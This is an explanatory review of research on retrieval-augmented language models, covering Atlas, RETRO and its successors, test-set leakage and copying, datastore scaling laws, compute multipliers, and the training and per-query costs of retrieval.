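Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested whether a small model with retrieval could learn a task from a handful of examples, which was then a strength of very large models. Their model, Atlas, built at Meta, combines a trainable retriever with a language model of up to 11 billion parameters. The language model uses the Fusion-in-Decoder design, in which it encodes each retrieved passage separately, together with the question, and then attends to all the encoded passages while writing its answer. The computation needed for encoding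 therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages, whereas the computation for attention in a single long prompt grows with the square of its length.

The system trains the retriever using the language model's predictions. For a question with a known answer, it measures the probability the model assigns to that answer when given each passage. It then trains the retriever to give higher scores to the passages that raised this probability. In pretraining, ordinary text with some words hidden replaces the question, and the hidden words replace the answer.

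Adding a retriever to a model that had already been pretrained achieved little. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on 64 examples from Natural Questions. The model without retrieval answered 6.5% of test questions correctly, and one that got a retriever only at fine-tuning answered 9.0%. Most of the improvement came from pretraining the language model to use retrieved passages, which raised the score to 39.9%. Training the retriever as well raised it to 45.0%.

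The 11-billion-parameter Atlas correctly answered 42.4% of Natural Questions after fine-tuning on 64 examples. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, correctly answered 39.6%, and Chinchilla 35.5%. Atlas had about a fiftieth of PaLM's parameters and used about a fiftieth as much pretraining compute.

Izacard and colleagues adjusted Atlas's weights on the 64 examples, while PaLM only saw examples in its prompt and had nothing to search. To compare Atlas with a model that also had documents, they cite an experiment with the much larger Gopher. With 15 examples and 50 passages per question from Google Search, Gopher answered 38.4% of questions correctly, about ten points more than without search. Atlas answered 38.7% correctly with the same number of examples and passages.

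So large models can benefit from search too, and the comparison with PaLM overstates what Atlas achieved. But Gopher had 25 times as many parameters as Atlas and did no better on these questions, even though its best result took 450 runs of the model per question. Gopher might have done better if it had been trained to use retrieved passages, as Atlas was.

On the MMLU exam, Atlas scored 47.9% with five examples per subject, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, and used about a ninth of the training compute. Retrieval added about seven points to an 11-billion-parameter model, but Atlas still scored nearly 20 points below Chinchilla. A datastore made up for smaller size much better on factual questions than on this exam.

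Atlas shows that answers can depend more on the datastore than on the weights. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club a player belonged to, using the 2017 answers. With a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, it gave the correct 2017 answer 57.7% of the time. When they swapped in a 2020 copy without further training, it gave the correct 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. A model of the same size without retrieval gave the correct 2017 answer only 12.1% of the time.

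### Was RETRO just copying?

Any language model gets an unfair advantage if test documents appear in its training text. The problem is worse for RETRO, which can look those documents up during the test. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, but some copies remained. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, retrieval lowered the largest model's perplexity from 10.65 to 2.22. Borgeaud and colleagues acknowledge that RETRO was exploiting partial copies of the test articles.

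To measure the effect of leakage from the training data, Borgeaud and colleagues took each 64-token chunk of test text, found its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and recorded the longest run of tokens the chunk shared with any of them. They then scored the models again on chunks with little overlap. Even when no chunk shared more than 8 consecutive tokens with its neighbours, RETRO did better than the model without retrieval. They concluded that leakage explained only a modest part of the gain, and that RETRO could also generalise from what it retrieved.

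RETRO's retrieval also helped on 23 Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited in September 2021, after the datastore was complete. It improved the largest model's score from 0.65 to 0.61, where lower is better. Interpolating between the models without retrieval suggests that this gain equals the effect of roughly two to four times as many parameters. The factor of ten holds for text such as C4, where close matches are more common.

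Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) challenged the conclusion about generalisation in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They pointed out that all of the improvement on a chunk could come from its overlapping tokens, even if there were only a few. They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter RETRO with 52 billion tokens of public text. For every token in the test text, they counted how many tokens in a row, ending with that one, also appeared in a retrieved neighbour, and compared the model's loss on that token with retrieval on and off.

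Retrieval cut the loss by 11% overall, with the largest reduction on GitHub code (42%) and the smallest on Wikipedia (3%). Almost all of the reduction came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved neighbours. The loss on tokens that ended a run of five shared tokens was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap, which suggests that RETRO was copying the retrieved text. On tokens that did not appear in the neighbours, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on average.

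Norlund and colleagues note that their model was small and their dataset was about 2.5% the size of DeepMind's. They also lacked the compute to train a separate model without retrieval, so they used RETRO with retrieval switched off as the baseline. This is probably a minor problem, since DeepMind's results for the two baselines were nearly identical. The small scale is a more serious limitation, because a larger model might make better use of passages that don't contain the next word.

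Overlap also covers more than mechanical copying. In Norlund and colleagues' analysis, a token counts as overlapping even if it is the only word in the sentence that the neighbours share. If RETRO retrieves a page about the Forth Bridge that contains "1890" and correctly predicts that date, the date counts as overlap. In one of DeepMind's examples, RETRO retrieved passages about the reception of other books while processing a new article about the novel *Great Circle*. The passages made it better at predicting that the next review came from *Publishers Weekly*. The name was in the retrieved text, but RETRO still had to infer that it belonged in an article about a different book.

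Copying is largely what a memory is for, since a system that altered an opening date would be wrong. Borgeaud and colleagues used the digits of pi to illustrate RETRO's abilities. Without retrieval, the model continued the sequence with only two correct digits, while RETRO found the sequence in its datastore and continued it correctly.

Copying weakens the claim that RETRO is equivalent to a much larger model. A model without retrieval has to get better at predicting text in general to lower its loss, so a lower loss usually comes with better performance on many other tasks. RETRO can reach the same loss by predicting passages with close matches in its database extremely well and the rest no better than it would without retrieval. Two models with equal scores on the Pile may therefore have very different abilities, as the results on question answering and MMLU suggest.

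Atlas gives some evidence that retrieved text can help without containing the answer. Izacard and colleagues inspected 50 MMLU questions that Atlas had answered correctly. For 26% of them, a retrieved passage stated everything needed to answer the question, and for another 44% the passages offered useful background. Only 2% had a passage with the exact question and its answer. In the full test, Atlas got 55% right when none of the retrieved passages contained the text of the correct option. The same-sized model without retrieval averaged 43.5%, though over all the questions rather than that subset. When Izacard and colleagues filtered out passages that might have leaked test questions, Atlas's overall score fell only from 56.4% to 55.8%.

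Norlund and colleagues suggest training RETRO on neighbours that have a similar meaning but different wording. The model would then be unable to lower its loss by copying and would have to learn to use the meaning of the passages.

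## How much pretraining can retrieval replace?

RETRO and Atlas showed that a small model with a datastore can sometimes match a much larger one. To measure how much pretraining retrieval can replace, researchers have to vary the model, its training text and its datastore. On simple factual questions, a datastore can replace more than 90% of the training compute. On the MMLU exam, adding a datastore improves results about as much as using roughly three to seven times the training compute, but it helps little on the hardest science questions.

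These estimates come mostly from three groups. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, attached a very large datastore to existing open models. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained models at Apple and then reused the training text as the datastore. Singh and colleagues trained much smaller models, varied all three quantities and fitted a scaling law to the results.

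| | Shao and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing, 1 to 13 billion parameters | New, 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters | New, 30 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Datastore | Up to 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages | The training text, about 1.2 trillion tokens | Up to 20 billion tokens of web pages, new or already seen |
| Embedder | 177 million parameters | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
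| Main measure | Perplexity and accuracy | Accuracy on MMLU | Probability of the correct answer |
| Main result | Gains continue as the datastore grows | Same effect as 4.9 times the training compute, on average | 91% of the gain with one datastore token per parameter |

### Factual questions and exams

Building a separate index for every datastore size would have taken too much compute, so Shao and colleagues searched the full datastore once for each question, kept the best 1,000 passages, and then discarded a random share of them. Keeping a tenth of the passages gives almost the same result as searching a datastore a tenth of the size. The model received the best three remaining passages.

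Retrieval from the full datastore raised the score of Llama-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. With fewer than 100 billion tokens in the datastore, it beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval on both tests. On MMLU, its score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%, and it did not beat the larger model at any datastore size tested.

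The most extreme match involved Pythia, a family of open models trained on 300 billion tokens each. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia with a datastore of 100 billion tokens did as well on factual questions as the 12-billion-parameter one without retrieval. Training took 1.8 × 10²¹ operations for the small model and 2.2 × 10²² for the large one, by the 6ND rule. Embedding the datastore takes only about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, because it needs just a forward pass through a small network. Retrieval therefore replaced over 90% of the training compute, although the larger model might have done better again with its own datastore.

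What a datastore contains can matter more than its size. Llama-2 7B scored 34.6% on Natural Questions whether it retrieved from Wikipedia alone or from the full 1.4-trillion-token datastore, because the benchmark's annotators took their answers from Wikipedia. On TriviaQA, it scored 72.9% with Wikipedia alone.

Fang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between recall and reasoning with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. On SimpleQA, a test of short questions about mostly obscure facts, retrieval raised the model's score from 1.5% to 74.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each, retrieval raised the score from 30.6% to 34.8%.

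Over 70% of SimpleQA's answers are in Wikipedia, so a model that has the right page mostly needs to copy from it. But the page has to be complete. A model scored 55.4% with a widely used copy of Wikipedia and 69.0% with a newer copy that Fang and colleagues extracted, partly because the newer copy kept tables and information boxes that the usual software drops. Adding the other web pages that SimpleQA's question writers had cited raised the score to 85.2%. GPQA's questions, by contrast, are hard for non-experts even with full use of the web, because the difficulty lies in working out what follows from the facts.

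A better datastore can still improve exam scores. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) filtered a web crawl for quality, cutting it from 894 billion words to 172 billion, and added textbooks, papers and mathematics. Retrieving ten passages per question raised Llama 3.1 8B from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices. Wikipedia alone raised it to only 43.0%. Some of the weak exam results in earlier work probably came from datastores that lacked suitable material. On GPQA, however, the same set-up added about three points in physics and chemistry and nothing in biology.

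### Turning accuracy into compute

Fang and colleagues trained five models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla made standard. They tested each on MMLU with and without retrieval, then estimated retrieval's compute multiplier at each budget.

| Training compute | Parameters | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 |
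| 1.90 × 10²² | 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 |

The multipliers come from an S-shaped curve fitted to the five scores without retrieval:

y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)))

Here y is the score, C is the training compute and C₀ is 2.48 × 10²². The curve starts at 0.25, the score from guessing, and levels off at 0.9407, which Fang and colleagues take as the highest attainable score.

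We can find the multiplier for the largest model by setting y to its score with retrieval, 0.8186, and solving for C. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.5686. Dividing 0.6907 by this gives 1.2147, so the exponential term is 0.2147. Its natural logarithm is −1.538, and dividing by −0.7968 gives 1.931. C is therefore 10^1.931, or about 85, times C₀. This equals 2.11 × 10²⁴ operations, 2.88 times the number used to train the model.

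The five multipliers average 4.86, and the drop to 2.88 suggests that retrieval is worth less to larger models. But some of the drop comes from the method, which compares a point on the curve with the compute of a real model that may not lie on the curve. At the largest budget, the curve predicts 77.7% without retrieval, but the model scored 76.3%, which corresponds to a budget of only 5.3 × 10²³ on the curve. With that budget as the baseline, the multiplier is 4.0.

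Doing the same for all five models gives multipliers of 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0. The multiplier still falls, but it nearly levels off by the end, and the odd rise at the second budget disappears. Five models are too few to settle which version is right, and the figure for the largest model comes from extending the curve well beyond the data.

The size of the benefit also depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, retrieval helped the smallest model more than twice as much as the largest (11.9 points against 5.5). But it removed 23% of the wrong answers at all five budgets, which resembles RETRO's constant proportional gain on web text. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) shows that this problem is general. Rescaling a score can reverse whether a larger model gains more from retrieval than a smaller one, even when the ranking of all the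 systems stays the same. The resources needed to reach a fixed score don't depend on how the score is scaled, which is a good reason to prefer a compute multiplier.

Because every model had the same datastore, the results also allow the comparison that Atlas and PaLM did not. With retrieval, the gap between the smallest and largest models narrowed from 28 points to 21, and the ranking stayed the same. The 36.8-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat the 77.8-billion-parameter model without it, but lost to the larger model with retrieval. These MMLU results support the view that training compute determines which of two similarly equipped systems is better, and they count against the view that capability depends on parameters alone.

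Retrieval helped more in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where the average multiplier was 6.2, than in the humanities, where it was 2.5. At the largest budget the figures were 3.5 and 1.6. One might have expected the largest gains in subjects that require memorising facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge may be harder to absorb during pretraining, and that the extra text may also give the model more room for computation. Individual subjects are hard to classify as either recall or reasoning, though, and the ten with the largest gains for the 6.4-billion-parameter model included medical genetics, philosophy and college physics.

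### Does retrieval add information or give better access to it?

Retrieval may help because the datastore contains facts the model never saw in training, or because it makes facts the model did see easier to use. Emadi adds a third possibility, that the model benefits from the extra computation it does on a longer prompt. A study has to separate these effects before its result is much help in deciding where to spend money.

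For the smallest model in Fang and colleagues' series, most of the gain from retrieval came from access to text it had already trained on. The full datastore held far more text than the model had trained on, and it raised the MMLU score from 48.7% without retrieval to 60.6%. When they cut the datastore down to the exact training text, the model still scored 58.6%, keeping 83% of the gain.

Singh and colleagues found much the same with smaller models and different tests. For models from 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving text from the training run gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest in lightly trained models and nearly vanished as training tokens per parameter increased.

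This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models need many exposures to a fact to store it efficiently. Fang and colleagues' largest training run went through most of its web text less than once, so it is not surprising that a model benefits from seeing a page again when it needs it. The finding also suggests that better training methods could recover some of the gain without retrieval, as Fang and colleagues conclude.

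They also tested extra computation without documents by having Llama 3.1 8B answer each question several times and taking the most common answer. On MMLU, voting raised the score from 71.6% to 75.3%, retrieval raised it to 77.7%, and the two together raised it to 81.0%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, voting raised the score from 48.7% to 55.9%, and retrieval raised it to 56.8%. A developer can therefore improve mathematics almost as much by using compute for more attempts as by adding retrieval. But since the gains largely add up, the documents must help in a way that repeated attempts don't.

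Leaked test questions explain some of the gain in mathematics. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500 in the open datasets they used. Removing documents that overlapped with the questions barely changed the MMLU results. It reduced the gain on MATH-500, but the remaining gain was still substantial. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, stricter filtering had little effect on Natural Questions but removed much of the improvement in perplexity, as one would expect from Norlund and colleagues' work on copying.

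### A scaling law with a datastore in it

Singh and colleagues measured loss per character, and only on the correct answer. Written out in full, their law is the usual formula minus a term for retrieval:

L = A/n^α + B/d^β + L₀ − G × n^(−δ) × s^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηr)

Here n, d and r are the numbers of parameters N, training tokens D and datastore tokens R, all in billions, and s is the number of training tokens per parameter divided by ten. G sets the size of the gain from retrieval. Smaller models gain more if δ is positive, and models with less training per parameter gain more if ζ is positive. If both were zero, retrieval would help every model equally.

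Both exponents came out positive on seven of nine tests. For Natural Questions, δ is 0.60, so a model ten times larger, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, gains a quarter as much from the same datastore. The value of ζ is 0.26, so giving a model of fixed size ten times as much training text cuts its gain by 45%. A law that gives every model the same benefit from the datastore predicts held-out results with an average error of 7.0%, and letting the benefit vary lowers the error only to 6.3%.

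The gain from retrieval grows roughly with the logarithm of the datastore size, R, so each tenfold increase in R adds about the same amount. In the median case, a datastore with one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain observed. A 3-billion-parameter model would therefore get most of the benefit from 3 billion tokens, and little more from 20 billion.

This seems to contradict Shao and colleagues, who saw no clear levelling off up to 1.4 trillion tokens. But the datastore sizes in the two studies barely overlap. Shao and colleagues' smallest datastore was 1% of the whole, or 14 billion tokens, close to the largest that Singh and colleagues tried. Shao and colleagues also plotted their results against the logarithm of datastore size, so a gain that adds the same amount with every tenfold increase appears as a straight line. Extending Singh and colleagues' fitted curve from 20 billion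 tokens to 1.4 trillion increases the gain by about a quarter. The same curve can therefore look almost flat when measured per additional token, yet show no levelling off on a logarithmic axis.

The choice of measure also matters. On the fitted curve, a random sample of 30 million tokens gives about 60% of the gain from 20 billion. A sample that small will rarely contain the answer to an obscure question, and Singh and colleagues found that the passages often matched the topic without stating the answer. Such text can make the correct answer more probable, but a model that has to produce an exact name usually needs a page containing that name. A larger sample is more likely to include such a page, which may be why accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising.

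The retriever can limit the gain too. When Shao and colleagues used the correct answers to reorder the retrieved passages, the results were much better than with any realistic method, so their datastore contained useful passages that the system failed to pick. BM25, the standard method for matching words, may cope better with growth than some alternatives. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports that BM25 takes the lead once a collection passes about 10 million tokens. If gains level off with one retriever, the retriever may therefore be responsible more than the text.

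### Do small or large models gain more?

Singh and colleagues' result reverses when they score the model's choice of answer instead of the probability it assigns to the correct one. On all six multiple-choice tests for which they could fit accuracy, larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval.

Suppose a question asks when the Forth Bridge opened and offers 1890, the correct date, and 1964, when the road bridge opened. A small model may give both dates a tiny probability, then make both a hundred times more probable after it receives a passage about crossings of the Forth. The correct answer becomes much more probable, but the model's choice doesn't change. A larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability before it sees the passage, so that probability has less room to rise, but the model can use the passage to tell the two bridges apart.

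Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The Pythia models scored near chance on MMLU even with 12 billion parameters, and retrieval hardly helped them. Retrieval did help the OLMo models, which were trained on more and better text. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where a model can often copy the answer from the retrieved text, even weak models benefited greatly.

In Fang and colleagues' series, however, MMLU accuracy rose most for the smallest model, probably because it was already well above chance before retrieval, at 48.7%. Models seem to need a certain reading ability before retrieval improves their exam answers. Beyond that point, better models have fewer mistakes left to correct. None of the three studies covers the whole range with one set of tests, so we can only guess where the gains start to shrink.

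### When does the saving pay for itself?

A compute multiplier counts only training. Retrieval also lengthens every prompt, so a developer who trains a smaller model pays part of the saving back with each question. Emadi describes the full cost as the sum of development, updates and the expected cost of every query. Ignoring updates, the two options cost the same after Q questions, where

Q = (training compute saved − compute to embed the datastore) / (extra compute per question)

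Fang and colleagues' 36.8-billion-parameter model with retrieval reached a score that, by their curve, would take 7.35 × 10²³ training operations without it. That is almost exactly the training budget of their 77.8-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly lower. Training the smaller model takes an estimated 5.6 × 10²³ fewer operations. Embedding 1.2 trillion tokens with a 0.6-billion-parameter network takes 1.4 × 10²¹, which is negligible by comparison.

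To estimate the compute used per question, we assume a 200-token question, a 100-token answer, and 100 retrieved passages of 300 tokens each. A second network, the reranker, scores each passage together with the question and passes the ten best to the language model. Each network uses two operations per parameter per token, and the search compares the question with every passage in the datastore.

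| Operations per question | 36.8 billion parameters, with retrieval | 77.8 billion parameters, without |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹³ |
| Reading ten passages | 22.1 × 10¹³ | 0 |
| Reranking 100 passages | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 0 |
| Searching the datastore | 0.8 × 10¹³ | 0 |
| Total | 31.1 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹³ |

The small model with retrieval uses 2.6 × 10¹⁴ more operations per question, which cancels the saving from pretraining after about 2.1 billion questions. A company's internal assistant may never answer that many, but a popular public service could do so quickly. Doubling the length of the retrieved passages roughly halves that number.

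Longer answers reverse this result. The larger model needs an extra 8.2 × 10¹⁰ operations for every token of the question or answer. At about 3,500 tokens, these operations equal all the compute that retrieval adds, and beyond that the smaller model takes less compute both to train and to run. A long chain of reasoning can easily exceed this length. A single search at the start then adds little to the total, but a system that searches repeatedly would need a new calculation.

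A lower multiplier doesn't always mean a lower break-even point either. For the 77.8-billion-parameter model, the multiplier is only 2.88, but retrieval saves more training compute, at 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the alternative is a retrieval-free model of about 133 billion parameters, the break-even point is around 2.7 billion questions under the same assumptions.

With very small models, preparing the datastore can take more compute than training. For Singh and colleagues' 30-million-parameter model, embedding the largest datastore took twelve times as much compute as training, while for their 3-billion-parameter model it took a quarter as much as training. A developer can share one index among many models, but someone must first spend the compute to build it.

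The estimate also leaves out memory, which is often the harder constraint. Comparing a question with billions of stored vectors takes few operations, but the computer has to read all of the vectors. According to Lyu and colleagues, Shao and colleagues' datastore needs more than 12 terabytes of working memory to avoid delays of several minutes. Lyu and colleagues fit their own index into 456 gigabytes by keeping approximate versions of the vectors in memory. Their system uses these to find a few hundred candidates, then ranks them again with exact vectors, which it can read from disk. The search takes less than a second on a single machine.

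## Why did retrieval built into pretraining not become standard?

RETRO learned to use a datastore during pretraining, but Singh and colleagues note that much of the later research adds retrieval when a finished model answers questions. This is probably because putting retrieved passages in the prompt gives most of the benefit and works with any model. That explanation is an inference from published experiments, since AI companies rarely explain why they drop a design. DeepMind still had people who knew the method. Sebastian Borgeaud, who co-wrote the RETRO paper, became a pretraining lead for Google's Gemini 3, according to The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025).

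### RETRO and GPT at matched size

DeepMind didn't release RETRO's code or weights, so researchers at NVIDIA and two American universities rebuilt the model for *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* They trained four versions, with 148 million to 9.5 billion parameters, on 330 billion tokens of text that also served as the datastore. For each version, they also trained a standard GPT without retrieval on the same text for the same number of steps. The GPTs were about 13–15% smaller because they lacked RETRO's extra parts.

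RETRO predicted held-out text better than GPT at every size, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. Its perplexity was 27% lower at the smallest size (12.99 versus 17.76) and 15% lower at the largest (6.72 versus 7.86). The RETRO with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 8.10, which came close to that of the GPT with 8.3 billion.

Very little of this carried over to other tasks. On nine tests that neither model was trained for, RETRO's average accuracy was only 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than GPT's. The researchers concluded that RETRO was much better on knowledge-intensive tests and about equal on the rest. But they counted only two of the nine as knowledge-intensive, BoolQ (yes/no questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most sensible continuation of a description). At the largest size, RETRO scored 3.4 points higher than GPT on BoolQ and 1.7 points lower on HellaSwag.

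The largest RETRO did worse than GPT on five of the nine tests. Its average was higher only because of two tests of logical inference, ANLI and HANS, on which GPT did about as well as guessing. Without those two, RETRO's average would have been 0.6 points below GPT's.

RETRO's writing was slightly better. It produced about a fifth fewer texts with repeated phrases and somewhat fewer names missing from the reference source. This might have appealed to a company that wanted a more factual model, but it offered little to one that wanted better reasoning. We can only guess whether this influenced any company's decision.

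### Passages in the prompt

The same researchers fine-tuned their models to answer questions using retrieved passages. RETRO normally receives passages through its separate encoder, but the researchers also built a variant, RETRO++, that puts the most relevant passage in the prompt and sends the rest to the encoder. The table gives each system's best result, measured as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

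| System | Where the passages go | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | No passages | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT | Prompt | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO | Encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| RETRO++ | Prompt and encoder | 54.1 | 66.7 |

Putting passages in an ordinary GPT's prompt gave it most of the gain that RETRO++ had over a GPT without passages. The ordinary GPT gained 14.8 points on Natural Questions, compared with 18 for RETRO++, and 15.8 points on TriviaQA, compared with 21.6. On Natural Questions, RETRO's encoder was also much less effective than the prompt for supplying passages, and moving a single passage from the encoder to the prompt raised RETRO's score by 13 points.

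Pretraining with retrieval still had some value, since RETRO++ beat GPT with retrieved passages by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 5.8 on TriviaQA. Some of that lead may come from the additional passages in RETRO++'s encoder.

*GPT vs RETRO* (2024) is less favourable to RETRO. It compares the two designs at five model sizes on six datasets. RETRO did better without further training, but GPT did better after full fine-tuning. At the two sizes tested this way, GPT averaged 34 and 42 points, and RETRO averaged 27 and 32.

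In 2023, the strongest argument for building retrieval into pretraining was that retrieved text could make an ordinary model less accurate. When the NVIDIA group put RETRO's top passage before the questions in their nine tests, the untuned GPT's accuracy fell to around 24.5%. They suspect that the passages were noisy and that GPT gave them too much weight. RETRO could handle such passages because it had been trained with them throughout.

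Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) had better results with the same basic approach in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They put retrieved documents in front of the input of unmodified models and found large improvements in text prediction across model sizes and kinds of text. Text prediction is a more forgiving test than answering questions in a set format.

Ram and colleagues also argue that changing a model's architecture, as RETRO does, makes it much harder to deploy, which is one of the few documented reasons against such designs. Customers who can reach a model only through an API, which accepts and returns text, can still use Ram and colleagues' method by adding a document to the prompt, but they can't add the cross-attention layers that RETRO needs. This probably gave prompt-level retrieval a large practical advantage once companies began selling access to their best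 models through APIs.

Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on examples of requests and good responses, then made ordinary models better at using passages. In the NVIDIA group's experiment, it raised the score of the largest GPT with passages from 24.4% to 29.8% on Natural Questions, without any training on that test. RETRO++ rose from 25.9% to 31.2%. Instruction tuning therefore added over five points to either model's score, while pretraining with retrieval added about one and a half.

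### Removing the encoder from a 48-billion-parameter RETRO

Several of the same researchers then tried a much larger model. In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) started with a 43-billion-parameter GPT already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention layers, which brought the total to 48 billion parameters, and trained the whole network on another 100 billion tokens while it retrieved from a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens. As a control, they trained the original GPT on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval.

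RETRO again predicted text much better than GPTs of the same size, matching GPTs with about four times as many parameters. Its lead did not shrink between 8 billion and 48 billion parameters, although it had shrunk as model size increased in the earlier study of smaller models.

Wang and colleagues next instruction-tuned both models on 128,000 examples. They switched RETRO's encoder off for this stage because searching the pretraining text would have returned noisy passages for these examples. They then tested RETRO with the encoder on and off. With it off, RETRO has the same structure as the 43-billion-parameter GPT. All the systems received the relevant text in their prompts. The scores measure how closely their answers matched the reference answers.

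| Test | GPT 43B | RETRO 48B, encoder on | RETRO 43B, encoder off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 52.4 | 57.0 | 57.4 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 53.9 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs) | 51.8 | 54.6 | 54.8 |

RETRO did slightly better on all five tests with the encoder off than with it on. Across the full set of eight short-answer tests, it improved on GPT by an average of about 7% with the encoder off and 6% with it on. The benefit of pretraining with retrieval was therefore in the ordinary weights.

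Wang and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model better at using information in its context, and the results support them. The gain was only 0.2 points on TriviaQA, but five to six points on NewsQA and NarrativeQA, where the test supplies the text to read. The three-point gain on DROP suggests that better reading can also help with some reasoning, at least when the necessary facts are in the model's context.

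The test was somewhat biased against the encoder, since instruction tuning had trained the model to work without it. Wang and colleagues propose instruction tuning with the encoder turned on as future work. But their result already gave developers a way to keep the improvement without running RETRO's retrieval components.

Simpler methods may also teach the same reading skill. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) puts related documents next to each other in the training text, so that a model can use one document to predict the next. This only requires reordering the text, and it improved reading comprehension and the use of retrieved passages. If RETRO's lasting benefit comes from practice with related text, an ordinary training pipeline can provide much of that practice.

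Developers can also add retrieval after pretraining. *RA-DIT* (2023) does this for Meta's LLaMA models through instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues report that the 65-billion-parameter version answered 35.2% of Natural Questions and 75.4% of TriviaQA correctly, fewer than their 43-billion-parameter RETRO did. Their GPT control also beat it, with 37.0% and 78.1%, so retrieval during pretraining does not explain most of the difference.

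### Was it too expensive?

Asai and colleagues identify significant additional training costs and substantial changes to the usual architecture as obstacles to pretraining with retrieval. They hoped that several institutions could share the costs. The published figures support this explanation only in part.

In the NVIDIA group's first study, training RETRO took 12% to 26% more GPU hours than training GPT at the three model sizes with published figures. For the 48-billion-parameter RETRO, the increase was only 2.58%, because Wang and colleagues used retrieval for the last 100 billion training tokens only.

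The first study's figures apparently omit the time needed to find the neighbours of every training chunk before training. The fastest reported speed was one search every 4 milliseconds on an eight-GPU machine. At that rate, searching for 5.3 billion chunks takes about 5,900 machine-hours. Training the study's 1.3-billion-parameter GPT took only 1,500 machine-hours, and training RETRO at that size reportedly took 180 more.

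For small models, then, the search can take longer than the training. But the number of searches depends on the amount of training text, not the model's size. A GPT with 100 times as many parameters would take roughly 100 times as long to train on the same text, and the search would add only about 4% to that time. A developer can also reuse the neighbours for several models. Expense is therefore a plausible reason for a university group to avoid RETRO, but a weak one for a company training a very large model.

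The preparation may have been more of a burden because it makes experiments less flexible. NVIDIA's software guide, *RETRO Model*, explains that the program saves each set of neighbours with labels that tie it to one training configuration, including the tokenizer, the length of the text samples and how the developer divided the data. Changing one of these can mean repeating the search. Developers often adjust their training data, so this would be a nuisance, though there is no direct evidence that it was the reason retrieval in pretraining did not become standard.

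Running the finished model takes less time and memory than one might expect. In the NVIDIA group's first study, a search took about 0.1 seconds and the index needed less than 400 gigabytes of memory. If RETRO searches once every 64 tokens, a 640-token answer takes ten searches, which add about a second. Storage is no reason to prefer prompt-level retrieval, which also needs an index.

But RETRO is more complicated to run. It has to search repeatedly as it generates text, and the retrieved passages become less relevant the longer it goes between searches. Searching after every token would keep them relevant, but would add about a minute to the same answer. Short questions are also a problem because the first 64-token chunk gets no retrieved text, so a question shorter than that gets none. Adding blank tokens to the left of the question solved this. A system that searches once and pastes the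 results into the prompt avoids both problems.

### Was it tied to one retriever and datastore?

A trained RETRO model can use passages from other sources. NVIDIA's software lets a user supply any passages directly, without searching the original index. In the first study, the researchers also replaced the datastore without retraining the model. With its pretraining text as the datastore, the 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO produced toxic text for 40% of test prompts, compared with 37% for GPT. With Wikipedia as the datastore, it did so for 35%.

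A more serious criticism is that RETRO's retriever is never trained to find text that helps the language model make predictions. In *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer*, Rubin and Berant trained the retriever and language model together from scratch. Their model uses vectors from its lower layers to search for earlier passages in the same document, then processes those passages in its upper layers. In a crime novel, for example, it might retrieve a scene from thousands of tokens earlier that helps it predict the next paragraph.

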